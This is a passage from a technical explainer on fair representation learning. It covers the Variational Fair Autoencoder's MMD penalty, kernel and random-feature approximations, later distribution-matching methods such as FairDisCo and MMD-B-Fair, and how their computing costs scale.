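The VFAE paper prints a minus sign before log q(y | z₁) in an objective that is maximised, which would reward wrong predictions. The sign was probably copied by mistake from Kingma and colleagues, who minimise their objective and so correctly use a minus sign. *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder* (Botros and Tomczak, 2018) restates the VFAE objective with a plus sign.

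According to *Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints* (2020), neither the generative model nor the inference model justifies this term. Kingma and colleagues disagree, saying that it follows from the variational principle if the model also infers the label probabilities, starting from a symmetric prior. Either way, the user has to choose α. Louizos and colleagues set it to 1 for the three fairness datasets, because s and y correlate there, but to 200 for a set of face photographs in which s was the direction of the light.

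*The Variational Fair Autoencoder* calls this model, without the MMD penalty, "VAE" in its experiments. Unlike the ordinary VAE of Kingma and Welling, it has the separate input s and the second layer.

### Why information about s still leaks

The model treats z₁ and s as independent, but the encoder's output can depend on s whenever the label does. In Adult, about 31% of men and 11% of women are high earners. If high earners are centred on 1 and everyone else on −1 along the coordinate from the example above, the average code is 0.31 − 0.69 = −0.38 for men and 0.11 − 0.89 = −0.78 for women. The encoder has stored only income, but a probe can infer from a high value that the person is more likely to be a man.

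Better networks or longer training would not prevent this, because the model draws y without regard to s and the data contradict that assumption. A larger α makes the leak worse by rewarding codes that separate the classes more clearly. Louizos and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty on the difference between the two groups' codes:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{VFAE}} = \mathcal{F}_{\text{VAE}} - \beta \, \ell_{\text{MMD}}(Z_{s=0}, Z_{s=1})$$

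Here Z_{s=0} and Z_{s=1} are the sets of z₁ codes in the two groups, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Whether the penalty conflicts with the bound depends on why information about s leaks into z. For a model without labels, Wang and colleagues show that penalising the statistical dependence between z and s does not change the best achievable value of the bound, because z and s are already independent at the optimum. The same reasoning applies to a penalty on group differences. If imperfect training causes the leak, the same solution therefore optimises both the penalty and the bound. If the label itself correlates with s, the two conflict, and a larger β removes more information about the label from z.

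### From feature averages to a kernel

The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is a distance between two distributions that statisticians use to test whether two samples come from the same source. To compute it, choose a function ψ that turns each code into a list of features, average the features in each group, and measure the distance between the averages. The VFAE uses the square of that distance:

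$$\ell_{\text{MMD}} = \left\| \frac{1}{N_0} \sum_{i=1}^{N_0} \psi(z_i) - \frac{1}{N_1} \sum_{j=1}^{N_1} \psi(z'_j) \right\|^2$$

where z₁, …, z_{N₀} are here the codes of the people in one group and z′₁, …, z′_{N₁} those in the other. If ψ(z) = z, the formula compares only the group means. If ψ(z) = (z, z²), it also compares the averages of the squares, so it detects a difference in spread. Each additional power of z brings in another *moment*, meaning the average of that power.

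Multiplying out the square leaves only inner products of features. Write k(a, b) for the inner product of ψ(a) and ψ(b). This function is the *kernel*, and the formula becomes

$$\ell_{\text{MMD}} = \frac{1}{N_0^2} \sum_{i,i'} k(z_i, z_{i'}) + \frac{1}{N_1^2} \sum_{j,j'} k(z'_j, z'_{j'}) - \frac{2}{N_0 N_1} \sum_{i,j} k(z_i, z'_j)$$

If k measures similarity, this is the average similarity within one group, plus the average within the other, minus twice the average between them. A program can compute it without listing the features, so there can be infinitely many of them.

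The Gaussian kernel makes use of this. For codes with one coordinate,

$$e^{-(a-b)^2} = e^{-a^2} e^{-b^2} \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \frac{(2ab)^n}{n!}$$

so its features are the powers 1, a, a², a³ and so on, each multiplied by a constant and by e^(−a²). Comparing the averages of all these features amounts to comparing the distributions in every respect. With unlimited data, the MMD under a Gaussian kernel is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

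An equivalent definition explains the word "maximum". *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives it as

$$\text{MMD}(P, Q) = \sup_{\|f\| \le 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{P}[f(X)] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[f(Y)]$$

The MMD is the largest gap between the averages of a function f in the two distributions, where f can be any weighted sum of the kernel's features whose weights have an overall size of at most 1.

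### Two groups with the same mean

Suppose one group has the codes 0 and 2, and both people in the other group have the code 1, so the means are equal. With the kernel k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²), the calculation is as follows.

| Comparison | Kernel values | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Within {0, 2} | 1, 1, 0.018, 0.018 | 0.509 |
| Within {1, 1} | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Between the groups | 0.368, 0.368, 0.368, 0.368 | 0.368 |

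The squared MMD is 0.509 + 1 − 2 × 0.368, or about 0.77. With ψ(z) = z it would be zero.

Louizos and colleagues object to LFR on this basis, because its fairness term compares only group averages and ignores higher moments. The codes above show the same pattern as the earlier example in which two men and two women had matching LFR averages. A probe that tests whether the code equals 1 identifies everyone's group correctly.

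Comparing higher moments as well as means improved accuracy in an earlier experiment. In *Learning unbiased features* (2014), Li, Swersky and Zemel, who later co-wrote the VFAE paper, trained a neural network to recognise 38 people from photographs taken under different lighting. They penalised differences between the lighting conditions in the activations of one hidden layer. Accuracy was 72% without the penalty, 78% with a linear kernel, which compares only means, and about 82% with a Gaussian kernel, which also compares higher moments. They had no validation set and reported the best results on the test images, so these figures are best cases rather than estimates of accuracy on new images.

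Moyer and colleagues call the MMD penalty "somewhat ad hoc", because it does not follow from the probabilistic model, but say it works quite well in practice. The penalty also does not constrain which members of a group receive which codes. Suppose two men have the codes 0 and 2, and so do two women. The penalty is zero even if the better-qualified man and the less-qualified woman both have the code 2. A pairwise distance regulariser would penalise that arrangement. In the VFAE, only the other terms of the objective discourage it.

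### Kernel width and small samples

The kernel is exp(−(a − b)²/γ), where the width γ determines how far apart two codes must be to count as different. The example used γ = 1. With γ = 100, the squared MMD between {0, 2} and {1, 1} falls from 0.77 to 0.0003, whereas two groups whose codes are all 0 and all 1 still have one of 0.02. A very wide kernel therefore responds mainly to differences in the mean, which is the weakness that Louizos and colleagues criticise in LFR. A very narrow kernel treats any two distinct codes as completely dissimilar, so the penalty provides no direction in which to move them during training.

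The estimate also depends on sample size, because the formula compares each code with itself as well as with the others, and those self-comparisons always give 1. Sutherland and Schneider (2015), in *On the Error of Random Fourier Features*, explain that these terms bias the estimate and that omitting them removes the bias. In the example with two people per group, omitting them reduces the result from 0.77 to 0.28. The bias is much smaller in a minibatch, the small random set of people used at each training step. With 50 people from each group and identical distributions, the estimate would be above zero on average, but by no more than 0.04. Because the bias shrinks as codes move closer together, it also pushes the encoder slightly towards bunching everyone's codes.

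### Random Fourier features

Comparing every pair of codes is slow for large minibatches, so Louizos and colleagues use a three-step approximation that returns to explicit features.

1. Draw D random frequencies and D random phases. The frequencies form a matrix W of standard normal numbers, with one row for each coordinate of the code and one column for each feature. The phases φ are uniform between 0 and 2π. The VFAE experiments use D = 500.
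2. Turn each code z into D cosines:

$$\psi(z) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{D}} \, \cos\left( \sqrt{\frac{2}{\gamma}} \, zW + \varphi \right)$$

3. Average each cosine in each group, and add up the squared differences between the averages.

The method rests on Bochner's theorem. Zhao and Meng (2014), in *FastMMD*, use it to show that a kernel that depends only on the difference a − b is, up to a constant factor, the average of cos(ω·(a − b)) over random frequencies ω. The kernel determines the distribution of the frequencies. To get from this formula to the features above, multiply the cosines of two codes that share a frequency and a phase:

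$$2\cos(\omega \cdot a + \varphi)\cos(\omega \cdot b + \varphi) = \cos(\omega \cdot (a - b)) + \cos(\omega \cdot (a + b) + 2\varphi)$$

The last term averages to zero over random phases, and the other term averages to the kernel.

In the earlier example, with codes {0, 2} and {1, 1}, a frequency ω contributes (1 − cos ω)² on average over the phases. At ω = 0.1 this is 0.000025, so the groups look almost the same. Zhao and Meng describe the procedure as wrapping the data around a circle. At ω = π, the codes 0 and 2 land on the same point and the code 1 lands directly opposite, so the contribution is 4. Averaging over the frequencies for the kernel exp(−(a − b)²) gives 0.77, as before.

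One random cosine can be far from the average (*Lecture notes* on kernel approximation, 2020), so the method averages over many. For this example, 500 features give an estimate that is typically off by about 0.07. Sutherland and Schneider tested the approximation on two samples of 1,000 points and found that the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√D, so halving it takes four times as many features. They also compared the random phases that the VFAE uses with a version that uses a sine and a cosine for each frequency. For a Gaussian kernel and the same number of features, the sine and cosine version always gives a less noisy estimate of a kernel value, but its advantage in their MMD test was mild.

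### Which kernel the formula fits

The VFAE paper gives its kernel as exp(−γ‖a − b‖²), but its random features approximate exp(−‖a − b‖²/γ). Zhao and Meng show that the kernel exp(−‖a − b‖²/(2σ²)) requires frequencies with variance 1/σ². The factor √(2/γ) in the VFAE formula gives them a variance of 2/γ, so 2σ² = γ. The stated kernel would need the factor √(2γ), so the two versions agree only when γ = 1. The earlier paper by Li and colleagues also divides the squared distance by its width parameter, which suggests that the kernel stated in the VFAE paper is a notational error.

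The difference matters for reimplementing the model because Louizos and colleagues do not give their value of γ. Botros and Tomczak use the same features with γ equal to twice the number of coordinates in the code, or 100 for Adult. Two random draws from a 50-dimensional standard Gaussian have an average squared distance of 100. Under exp(−‖a − b‖²/γ), two such codes have a kernel value of about e^(−1), or 0.37, which is far enough from 0 and 1 to be useful. Under the stated kernel it would be e^(−10,000), so every code would be similar only to itself and the penalty would have almost no influence on training.

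### More than two groups

If s has more than two values, the VFAE compares each group's codes with the codes of everyone together and adds up the results:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell_{\text{MMD}}(Z_{s=k}, Z)$$

Li and colleagues had used this formula for five lighting conditions, where it takes five comparisons instead of the ten needed for all pairs. The formula doesn't reduce to the two-group penalty when K = 2. With two groups of equal size, the average features of the pool lie halfway between the two groups' averages, so each group contributes a quarter of the squared MMD between them, and the sum is half of it. If the groups make up 90% and 10% of the data, the sum is 0.82 times the squared MMD, and nearly all of it comes from the smaller group. The effect of a given β therefore depends on the formula and the group sizes.

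Wang and colleagues say that the MMD penalty does not extend easily to sensitive variables that are continuous or have more than two values. The formula above handles more than two values, but continuous variables remain a problem. To use age in years, for example, someone would first have to divide it into bands.

### Training and using the model

Each training step uses a minibatch of 100 people. The program samples z₁ and z₂ from the encoders' distributions, computes the bound and the classification term, and groups the z₁ codes by s to compute the penalty. The optimiser Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, then updates all the networks at once.

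The MMD penalty is a single number for the whole minibatch, while the bound sums contributions from the 100 people in it. Kernel values lie between 0 and 1, so the exact squared MMD cannot exceed 2. Louizos and colleagues therefore multiply the penalty by the minibatch size to make it comparable to the bound. For the fairness datasets, they then tune the penalty's strength further on validation data.

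After training, the data owner needs only the encoder for z₁, plus the classifier if the owner will also make the predictions. Louizos and colleagues make predictions from a random code drawn from a person's cloud instead of from its centre, because they found that the extra noise helps to hide s. Suppose a man's cloud is centred on 0.2 and a woman's on 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. A probe given the centres can always tell these two people apart, but one given a single random code from either cloud is right at most 54% of the time. However, encoding the same applicant twice gives two different codes, which can lead to different decisions.

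## Later distribution-matching penalties

The VFAE's penalty compares random codes, and its size depends on a kernel width that the user chooses. Some later methods change the penalty but keep the variational autoencoder, and others use a similar penalty without an autoencoder. Several can also encode new people without knowing their value of s, which the VFAE cannot do.

### A new second layer

Botros and Tomczak redesigned the VFAE's second layer in 2018. The VFAE's encoder for z₂ receives only z₁ and the label. In deep VAEs, an encoder like this often outputs the prior for every record, which makes z₂ useless. Botros and Tomczak's model, H-VFAE, feeds the record directly to this encoder. It also replaces the standard Gaussian prior, which pulls codes towards the origin, with a *VampPrior*, the average of the distributions the encoder outputs for a set of artificial records. The values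 of these records are learned during training, much like LFR's prototypes.

Another penalty applies to the mutual information between z₁ and s given the record. It compares the distributions that the encoder outputs for the same record when s = 0 and when s = 1. The penalty is zero if the encoder ignores s, but z₁ can still reveal s through correlated attributes such as occupation.

On Adult, the new design with an MMD penalty was 82.2% accurate, and the groups' average predictions differed by 3.3 points. The VFAE was less accurate, at 81.3%, but had a smaller gap of 2.5 points. When only 5% of people had a recorded value of s and the model inferred the rest, the mutual-information penalty gave 82.3% accuracy and a 4.9-point gap, compared with 81.5% and 8.1 points for the VFAE with MMD. Botros and Tomczak suggest that MMD did worse because it needs known values of s.

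### FairDisCo: an exact sum over pairs

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Representation Learning*, removed the random sampling from the penalty. They were mainly responding to methods that limit the mutual information between z and s. Some of these methods penalise the KL term, but this also removes information about the rest of the record. Others train an adversary, a second network that is trained to predict s from z, and this training can be unstable.

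Their model, FairDisCo, is the simplest VFAE, without labels or a second layer, plus a penalty on

$$V^2(z, s) = \sum_{s} \int |p(z, s) - p(z)\,p(s)|^2 \, dz$$

This is zero only if z and s are independent. Liu and colleagues call it *distance covariance*, a name that statisticians usually give to a related but different measure. If the two groups make up shares p₀ and p₁ of the data, it becomes

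$$V^2(z, s) = 2 p_0^2 p_1^2 \int (q_0(z) - q_1(z))^2 \, dz$$

where q₀ and q₁ are the averages of the encoder's clouds in each group. The factor in front is 0.125 for groups of equal size but only 0.016 for a 90–10 split, so the same β has about an eighth of the effect.

Multiplying out the square leaves integrals of products of Gaussian clouds, and these have an exact solution:

$$\int N(z; \mu_i, \sigma_i^2)\, N(z; \mu_j, \sigma_j^2)\, dz = N(\mu_i; \mu_j, \sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2)$$

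The right-hand side is the height, at one cloud's centre, of a Gaussian around the other cloud's centre whose variance is the sum of the two variances. Calling this height κᵢⱼ gives

$$\int (q_0 - q_1)^2 \, dz = \frac{1}{N_0^2} \sum_{i,i'} \kappa_{ii'} + \frac{1}{N_1^2} \sum_{j,j'} \kappa_{jj'} - \frac{2}{N_0 N_1} \sum_{i,j} \kappa_{ij}$$

where i and i′ run over one group and j and j′ over the other. This is the MMD formula with κ as the kernel. Take the earlier example, with one group's clouds centred on 0 and 2 and both of the other group's centred on 1. If every cloud has a standard deviation of 0.5, κ is exp(−(μᵢ − μⱼ)²)/√π. The integral is therefore the earlier squared MMD of 0.77 divided by √π, or 0.44.

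The variance the encoder assigns to each person's code therefore replaces the kernel width. Liu and colleagues show that an exact MMD between the groups' distributions, with the kernel exp(−γ‖a − b‖²), has the same form as FairDisCo's integral apart from a constant factor and an extra variance of 1/(2γ). The integral is therefore the limit of a rescaled MMD as the kernel width approaches zero. Such a narrow kernel gives no useful gradient when it compares single sampled codes, but it works here because it compares whole distributions, which overlap.

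A drawback is that the heights shrink quickly as the code gets longer. For two identical clouds with a standard deviation of 1, κ is 0.28 with one coordinate and 0.00004 with the eight that Liu and colleagues use. This helps explain why they tried β up to 10¹⁰. With the 50 coordinates that the VFAE uses for the Adult dataset, κ would be below 10⁻²⁷.

Liu and colleagues compared FairDisCo with four other models, using random forests as predictors and probes. They scored predictions by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. On the Adult dataset, at parity gaps of about 0.01 or less, FairDisCo's AUC for predicting income was 14.9% and 13.5% higher than those of the two best competitors, both of which penalise mutual information.

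The VFAE also did worse than FairDisCo, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the VFAE's biased estimate of the MMD. That can't be the whole explanation, because FairDisCo's minibatch formula also overestimates the difference between groups by comparing each record's code distribution with itself. The noise from sampling codes may matter more.

On Heritage Health, nearly all the models had parity gaps below 0.002. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the weak link between age group and hospital stays in the data. The gaps may also be small because few patients have a stay, and a classifier that almost never predicts one has almost no gap.

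### PdFairDisCo: adding the outcome label

FairDisCo's codes serve no particular task, which can make them poor at any given one. Yamada, Konishi and Kawahara (2026), in *Predictive Fair Representation Learning with Variational Autoencoders*, add a *triplet loss* for cases where the outcome label is available. For each person, the program picks one person with the same label and one with a different label, and computes

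$$\max(\|z - z_{\text{same}}\| - \|z - z_{\text{different}}\| + 1, \; 0)$$

If the person with the same label is at distance 2 and the person with the different label is at distance 2.5, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero once the second person is at least 1 unit farther away than the first. Like PFR, this loss pulls selected pairs together, but it selects them by recorded outcome instead of by a judgement about who is equally deserving. Any bias in the labels therefore affects the codes.

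Yamada and colleagues tested the model, PdFairDisCo, on Adult, German credit, COMPAS and Default (30,000 credit-card clients), with gender as the sensitive variable. They also trained an ordinary neural classifier with an MMD penalty on its last hidden layer. In the table, the equalized odds gap is the difference in true-positive rates plus the difference in false-positive rates.

| Dataset | Accuracy: FairDisCo | Accuracy: PdFairDisCo | Accuracy: classifier with MMD | Gap: FairDisCo | Gap: PdFairDisCo | Gap: classifier with MMD |
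|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.845 | 0.329 | 0.066 | 0.097 |
| German credit | 0.687 | 0.707 | 0.815 | 0.439 | 0.522 | 0.254 |
| COMPAS | 0.585 | 0.632 | 0.624 | 0.170 | 0.154 | 0.167 |
| Default | 0.789 | 0.800 | 0.808 | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.033 |

The triplet loss improved accuracy on all four datasets. The gap on Adult also fell sharply, but this is harder to interpret because Yamada and colleagues tried nine weights for the triplet loss and chose the one with the smallest gap on validation data, while FairDisCo had one fixed setting.

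The neural classifier with MMD, which has no decoder, did about as well as PdFairDisCo on three datasets and much better on German credit. However, on that dataset it was trained on about 800 people, while PdFairDisCo's final random forest was trained on about 105, and the test set had only 45.

Yamada and colleagues also tried oversampling, which repeats people from the smaller group until the groups are equal in size. *Post-oversampling* copies their codes, while *pre-oversampling* copies their records and encodes each copy separately, so copies of the same record get different random codes. Both methods change the training data for the predictor and the probe but leave the encoder unchanged.

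Pre-oversampling cut the probe's accuracy on COMPAS from 0.778 to 0.517, which Yamada and colleagues count as a gain in fairness because they treat 0.5 as ideal. But 81% of the defendants are men, so always guessing "man" would be more accurate than either result. A probe trained on balanced groups is less likely to favour that guess, so its accuracy can fall even if the codes contain as much information about gender as before. Pre-oversampling also raised the equalized odds gap on COMPAS to 0.249. Post-oversampling reduced the gap on COMPAS and German credit but increased it on the other two datasets.

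### Kernel measures in other recent autoencoders

In *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy*, Hyrup, Panagiotou and colleagues (2025) use a VAE to generate synthetic records that a data owner could publish. They assume that nobody knows in advance what users will predict, so their model, FLIP, has no target label. It first learns to reproduce the data. A second training phase then makes the groups' codes more alike while penalising drift from the first-phase model.

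FLIP measures similarity by *centred kernel alignment*, a normalised version of a kernel measure of dependence. In the linear form that Hyrup and colleagues give, it compares how the coordinates vary together in each group. Doubling every code in one group leaves the measure unchanged, so it is a weaker constraint than an MMD with a Gaussian kernel. On average across four census datasets, FLIP's synthetic data raised the error rate of a classifier predicting sex by 67% relative to real data, and lowered the AUC of downstream predictors by 10%. A predictor trained on synthetic records still takes real applicants' records as input, and those contain the patterns that FLIP removed from the synthetic data.

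In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) adjust the outputs of a trained predictor. Their method needs an estimate of a hidden trait, such as a student's ability, that is independent of s. Their robustness experiments include a VAE with an MMD penalty and a one-dimensional code.

### MMD-B-Fair: making a statistical test fail

*MMD-B-Fair* (Deka and Sutherland, 2023) drops the autoencoder and trains a network to turn each record into features. Its penalty is the power of a two-sample test, which checks whether samples from two groups come from the same distribution. *Power* is the probability that the test detects a difference that exists. Training lowers the power of a test between the sensitive groups and raises the power of a test between people with different outcomes. A classification loss helps the features predict each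 person's outcome.

They use power because an objective built on the ratio of the MMD to its noise could keep improving the outcome test long after that test almost always succeeded, and neglect the sensitive groups. Power cannot exceed 1. For a test that splits the data into b blocks and averages the squared MMD over them, it is approximately

$$\Phi\left( \sqrt{b} \, \frac{\text{MMD}^2}{\sqrt{V}} - t \right)$$

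where V is the variance of one block's estimate, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, and t is 1.645 for a test with a 5% rate of false alarms. When the first term in the brackets is 0, 1.645 or 5, the power is 0.05, 0.5 or 0.9996. Raising that term from 5 to 10 would therefore add almost nothing.

The formula describes a block test because the usual MMD test needs a threshold that takes a lot of computation to estimate. With that threshold, training rarely reduced the test's power for the sensitive groups below about 0.5. Deka and Sutherland also use Gaussian kernels of several widths and penalise the one that best separates the groups. This prevents group differences from remaining at a scale that a single kernel would not detect.

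One version of the method compares whole groups to target demographic parity. It can learn s and the outcome from separate datasets, but it works poorly when the two are strongly correlated, because hiding s then also hides the outcome. The other version targets equalized odds by comparing groups among people with the same outcome.

On Adult, a neural-network probe could not predict sex better than chance from either version's features. However, a two-sample test with a learned kernel, applied to 64 samples at a time, still detected a difference in the parity version's features more often than false alarms would explain. A probe that classifies people one at a time can therefore miss a small difference between groups. The test found less difference in the equalized odds version's features.

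Deka and Sutherland then reused features trained for one Heritage Health task to predict five other medical conditions. The equalized odds version had accuracies of 67% to 73% and parity gaps of 4 to 18 points. The competing method that was most accurate on most of these tasks had gaps of 15 to 46 points. Another competing method had gaps below 3 points, but its accuracy was as low as 54%.

### FmCF: matching each group to a Gaussian

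Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025), in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, also train an encoder without a decoder. Their method, FmCF, uses the *characteristic function* of a distribution, which gives the average cosine and sine of the codes at each frequency t:

$$\varphi(t) = \mathbb{E}[e^{i t \cdot z}] = \mathbb{E}[\cos(t \cdot z)] + i \, \mathbb{E}[\sin(t \cdot z)]$$

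Two distributions P and Q are identical if and only if their characteristic functions φ_P and φ_Q are. To measure the distance between P and Q, the program draws random frequencies t and averages |φ_P(t) − φ_Q(t)|² over them.

This estimates the same kind of quantity as the VFAE's random Fourier features. If a and a′ are independent codes from P, and b and b′ are independent codes from Q, then

$$|\varphi_P(t) - \varphi_Q(t)|^2 = \mathbb{E}\cos(t \cdot (a - a')) + \mathbb{E}\cos(t \cdot (b - b')) - 2\,\mathbb{E}\cos(t \cdot (a - b))$$

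By Bochner's theorem, averaging each cosine over the random frequencies gives a kernel, so the expression becomes a squared MMD. Frequencies drawn from a standard normal distribution give the kernel exp(−‖a − b‖²/2). For the codes {0, 2} and {1, 1}, the expression at frequency t equals (1 − cos t)², and the VFAE's features give the same value when averaged over their random phases. FmCF needs no phases because it computes both a cosine and a sine at each frequency. Weighting all frequencies equally would instead give FairDisCo's integral, up to a constant.

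What differs is the target. The VFAE compares the groups with each other, whereas FmCF compares each group with a standard Gaussian, whose characteristic function is exp(−‖t‖²/2):

$$\sum_{s} \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left| e^{-\|t_j\|^2/2} - \hat\varphi_s(t_j) \right|^2$$

Here k is the number of frequencies and φ̂ₛ is the characteristic function estimated from group s in the minibatch. Sinigaglia and colleagues say that a fixed target makes training simpler and more stable. If both groups match the Gaussian, they also match each other, but the penalty can be large when the groups match each other and not the Gaussian. For example, if half the codes in each group are 1 and the other half are −1, the MMD between the groups is zero, but each group adds about 1.01 to the FmCF penalty at t = π.

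Without a decoder, the code keeps only what helps with the training task. Sinigaglia and colleagues accept this because retraining for a new task takes little compute. But dropping the decoder gives up the reuse by third parties that originally made fair representations attractive.

Sinigaglia and colleagues also offer a simpler version, FmSS, because the number of frequencies needed for a reliable estimate grows rapidly with the length of the code. FmSS pushes each coordinate's mean towards 0 and its variance towards 1 in every group. If the groups' means are equal, the best logistic regression for predicting s ignores the code. A non-linear probe may still predict s if the variances or other features differ, as it would with the groups {0, 2} and {1, 1}. Sinigaglia and colleagues intend FmSS for classifiers whose last layer is a logistic regression, and they acknowledge that its codes may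 still contain information about s.

### What the encoder needs at decision time

All these methods use values of s in training, but they differ in what they need to encode a new person.

| Method | Outcome labels in training | Input for a new person |
|---|---|---|
| H-VFAE | Yes | Record and s, which the model can infer if it is missing |
| FairDisCo | No | Record and s |
| PdFairDisCo | Yes | Record and s |
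| MMD-B-Fair | Yes | Record only |
| FmCF and FmSS | Yes | Record only |

The method of Generali Lince and colleagues also requires s for each prediction. FLIP uses s to train and to generate data, but its downstream predictor works on ordinary records, so applicants do not need to be encoded.

An autoencoder does not need the sensitive variable s as an input. *CAD-VAE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) encodes the record alone, although it separates sensitive information with classifiers instead of a kernel measure. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) does not use an autoencoder, but it also computes its representation from the record alone. It penalises distance covariance and, unlike the VFAE, allows continuous sensitive variables.

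An encoder that takes only the record as input also encodes a man and a woman with otherwise identical records the same way, which the VFAE and LFR do not guarantee.

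## How computing cost grows with the data

A dataset of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of people roughly quadruples the pairs. iFair's fairness loss covers every pair. The VFAE compares codes only within minibatches of 100, so its computation grows in proportion to n. Much of this difference comes from the training method, because a pairwise loss can also be estimated from small batches.

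### Pairs in a dataset and pairs in a batch

The table shows the number of comparisons for the three fairness datasets in the VFAE paper, assuming every record is used for training. A pass means going through all the records once.

| Dataset | People | Pairs in the whole dataset | Pairs within batches of 100, per pass | Distances from people to ten prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 499,500 | 49,500 | 10,000 |
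| Adult | 45,222 | 1.02 billion | 2.2 million | 452,220 |
| Heritage Health | 147,473 | 10.9 billion | 7.3 million | 1.5 million |

Adding one person to the Adult dataset adds about 50 comparisons per pass for the VFAE and 45,222 for a regulariser that sums over all pairs. The VFAE also updates its networks after every batch, or 453 times per pass through Adult, whereas iFair's optimiser, L-BFGS, needs the full loss for every step.

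Lahoti and colleagues trained iFair on one of three random parts of each dataset. If the parts were equal, this cut the number of pairs to about a ninth, or 133 million for their 48,842 Adult records. The linear program of Dwork and colleagues would be harder to solve at this scale, because it has two inequalities for each pair and would have 2.04 billion constraints for Adult.

### What iFair's prototypes save

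iFair's prototypes save comparisons only in the encoder, not in the fairness loss. Each distance in Adult covers 101 columns, so assigning everyone to ten prototypes takes about 46 million multiplications, while the fairness loss takes about 103 billion. Storing the target distances, as the FairDiverse version of iFair does, avoids measuring them again at each step, but at 8 bytes each they would fill 8 GB for Adult and 87 GB for Heritage Health.

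Tuning multiplies the computation required. Lahoti and colleagues tried three prototype counts and six values for each of two loss weights, with three random starts per setting. Testing every combination would take 324 training runs per dataset.

Algebra removes only part of the sum. For each pair, the loss is the squared distance between the codes, plus the squared distance between the records, minus twice the product of the two distances. With Euclidean distances, the sums of squares do not require going through the pairs:

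$$\sum_{i,j} \|z_i - z_j\|^2 = 2n \sum_i \|z_i\|^2 - 2 \Big\| \sum_i z_i \Big\|^2$$

The product has no such shortcut, because each distance is a square root. Penalising changes in *squared* distance would avoid the square roots and reduce the computation on Adult to roughly 45,222 × 101², or 461 million, multiplications. However, it would give more weight to pairs that are far apart, whereas individual fairness is mostly about people who are close together.

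After training, iFair is cheap to use. Encoding a new applicant takes one distance per prototype, however many people were in the training data.

### PFR's graphs and solver

PFR's loss includes only pairs with an edge in one of its two graphs. In the synthetic admissions experiment, Lahoti and colleagues sampled about n log₂ n pairs for judgement. The same rule would require about 700,000 judgements for Adult, or 0.07% of its pairs. At ten seconds each, human judges would need more than 1,900 hours.

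Fewer judgements may be enough. With 600 sampled pairs, one per applicant, PFR's predictions had a consistency of 90% on the fairness graph. On the crime data, consistency was 59% with judgements for 10% of the training communities and 68% with the full graph. Coming close to the full result required judgements for 30% to 40% of the communities.

The graphs built from quantiles are less sparse. With two groups of equal size and ten quantiles, each person has an edge to a tenth of the other group, so 5% of all pairs have an edge. For the 8,803 defendants in PFR's version of COMPAS, that would be about 1.9 million edges, and the number still grows with the square of n. A program doesn't have to go through the edges one by one, because everyone in the same quantile of a group has edges to the same people. It needs only the number of people in each quantile of each group and the sum of their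 records.

The neighbour graph has few edges, but finding them by brute force means computing the distance between every pair of data points. This happens only once, before the optimisation, whereas iFair's loss requires pairwise distances repeatedly during it.

The PFR paper gives the solver's running time as O(N³), where N elsewhere in the paper is the number of people. This is far too high for the linear version, which needs the eigenvectors of a matrix with one row and one column per attribute. COMPAS has 429 attributes and 8,803 people, so the cube is 79 million rather than 682 billion. Only the non-linear version has a matrix with one row per person, which would take up 16 GB for Adult.

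### Whether random features save time

Louizos and colleagues say that random Fourier features are "typically much faster" than the full MMD, but they give no timings. At their own settings, random features require more function evaluations. A batch of 100 codes with 500 features requires 50,000 cosines, while the exact formula requires at most 100 × 100 = 10,000 kernel values, about half of which are duplicates because k(a, b) = k(b, a).

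Computing a cosine takes about as much work as computing a kernel value, since each combines all 50 coordinates of the code before applying one function. The features therefore require about 2.5 million multiplications per batch, and the kernel values require at most 0.5 million. The features require less computation only when the batch is larger than the number of features, or about twice that number if the program skips duplicate kernel values. In a batch of 10,000, 5 million cosines would replace 100 million kernel values.

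Neither the exact penalty nor the random-feature approximation accounts for most of the computation in training. With 101 input columns, the VFAE's four networks for Adult take about 6.6 million multiplications to process a batch, not counting gradients. The exact penalty would add about 8% to this and the random features about 38%. With batches of 100, the exact formula therefore needs fewer multiplications and avoids the approximation error that random features introduce. Running times also depend on the hardware and the code.

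### Sampling pairs instead of summing them

A pairwise method can use a random sample of pairs at each step instead of every pair. If all pairs are equally likely to be drawn, the average loss over the sample is an unbiased estimate of the average over all pairs, and the same is true of the gradient. In the earlier example with Anna, Carla and Ben, the squared changes were 0.354, 0.204 and 0.021, which sum to 0.579. Drawing one pair and multiplying its value by three gives an estimate of 1.062, 0.612 or 0.063, and the average of these estimates is also 0.579.

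The program could also draw 100 people and use all 4,950 pairs among them. Each person appears in 99 of these pairs, so the estimate is noisier than one from 4,950 independently drawn pairs, though it is unbiased too. With sampled pairs, iFair would need a different optimiser, such as Adam, because sampling noise can be larger than the changes in gradient that L-BFGS relies on.

iFair's computation therefore grows quadratically because it trains on the full batch. MMD is also a sum over pairs, and computing it on all the data scales the same way. Lee, Kim and colleagues compute it on all the data in *Fast and Efficient MMD-Based Fair PCA via Optimization over Stiefel Manifold*, where they look for a linear projection that keeps as much of the data's variance as possible while bringing the MMD between two groups close to zero. They leave training on random samples to future work. In *Fair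 Streaming Principal Component Analysis*, Lee, Cho and colleagues object that existing methods for fair projections need access to the entire dataset, which is impractical when memory is limited.

For small datasets, the number of attributes can affect running time more than the number of people. Lee, Kim and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that solves an optimisation problem over a square matrix with one row per attribute. When they increased the number of attributes from 20 to 100 on synthetic data with 240 people per group, the earlier method's running time rose steeply, while theirs stayed low.

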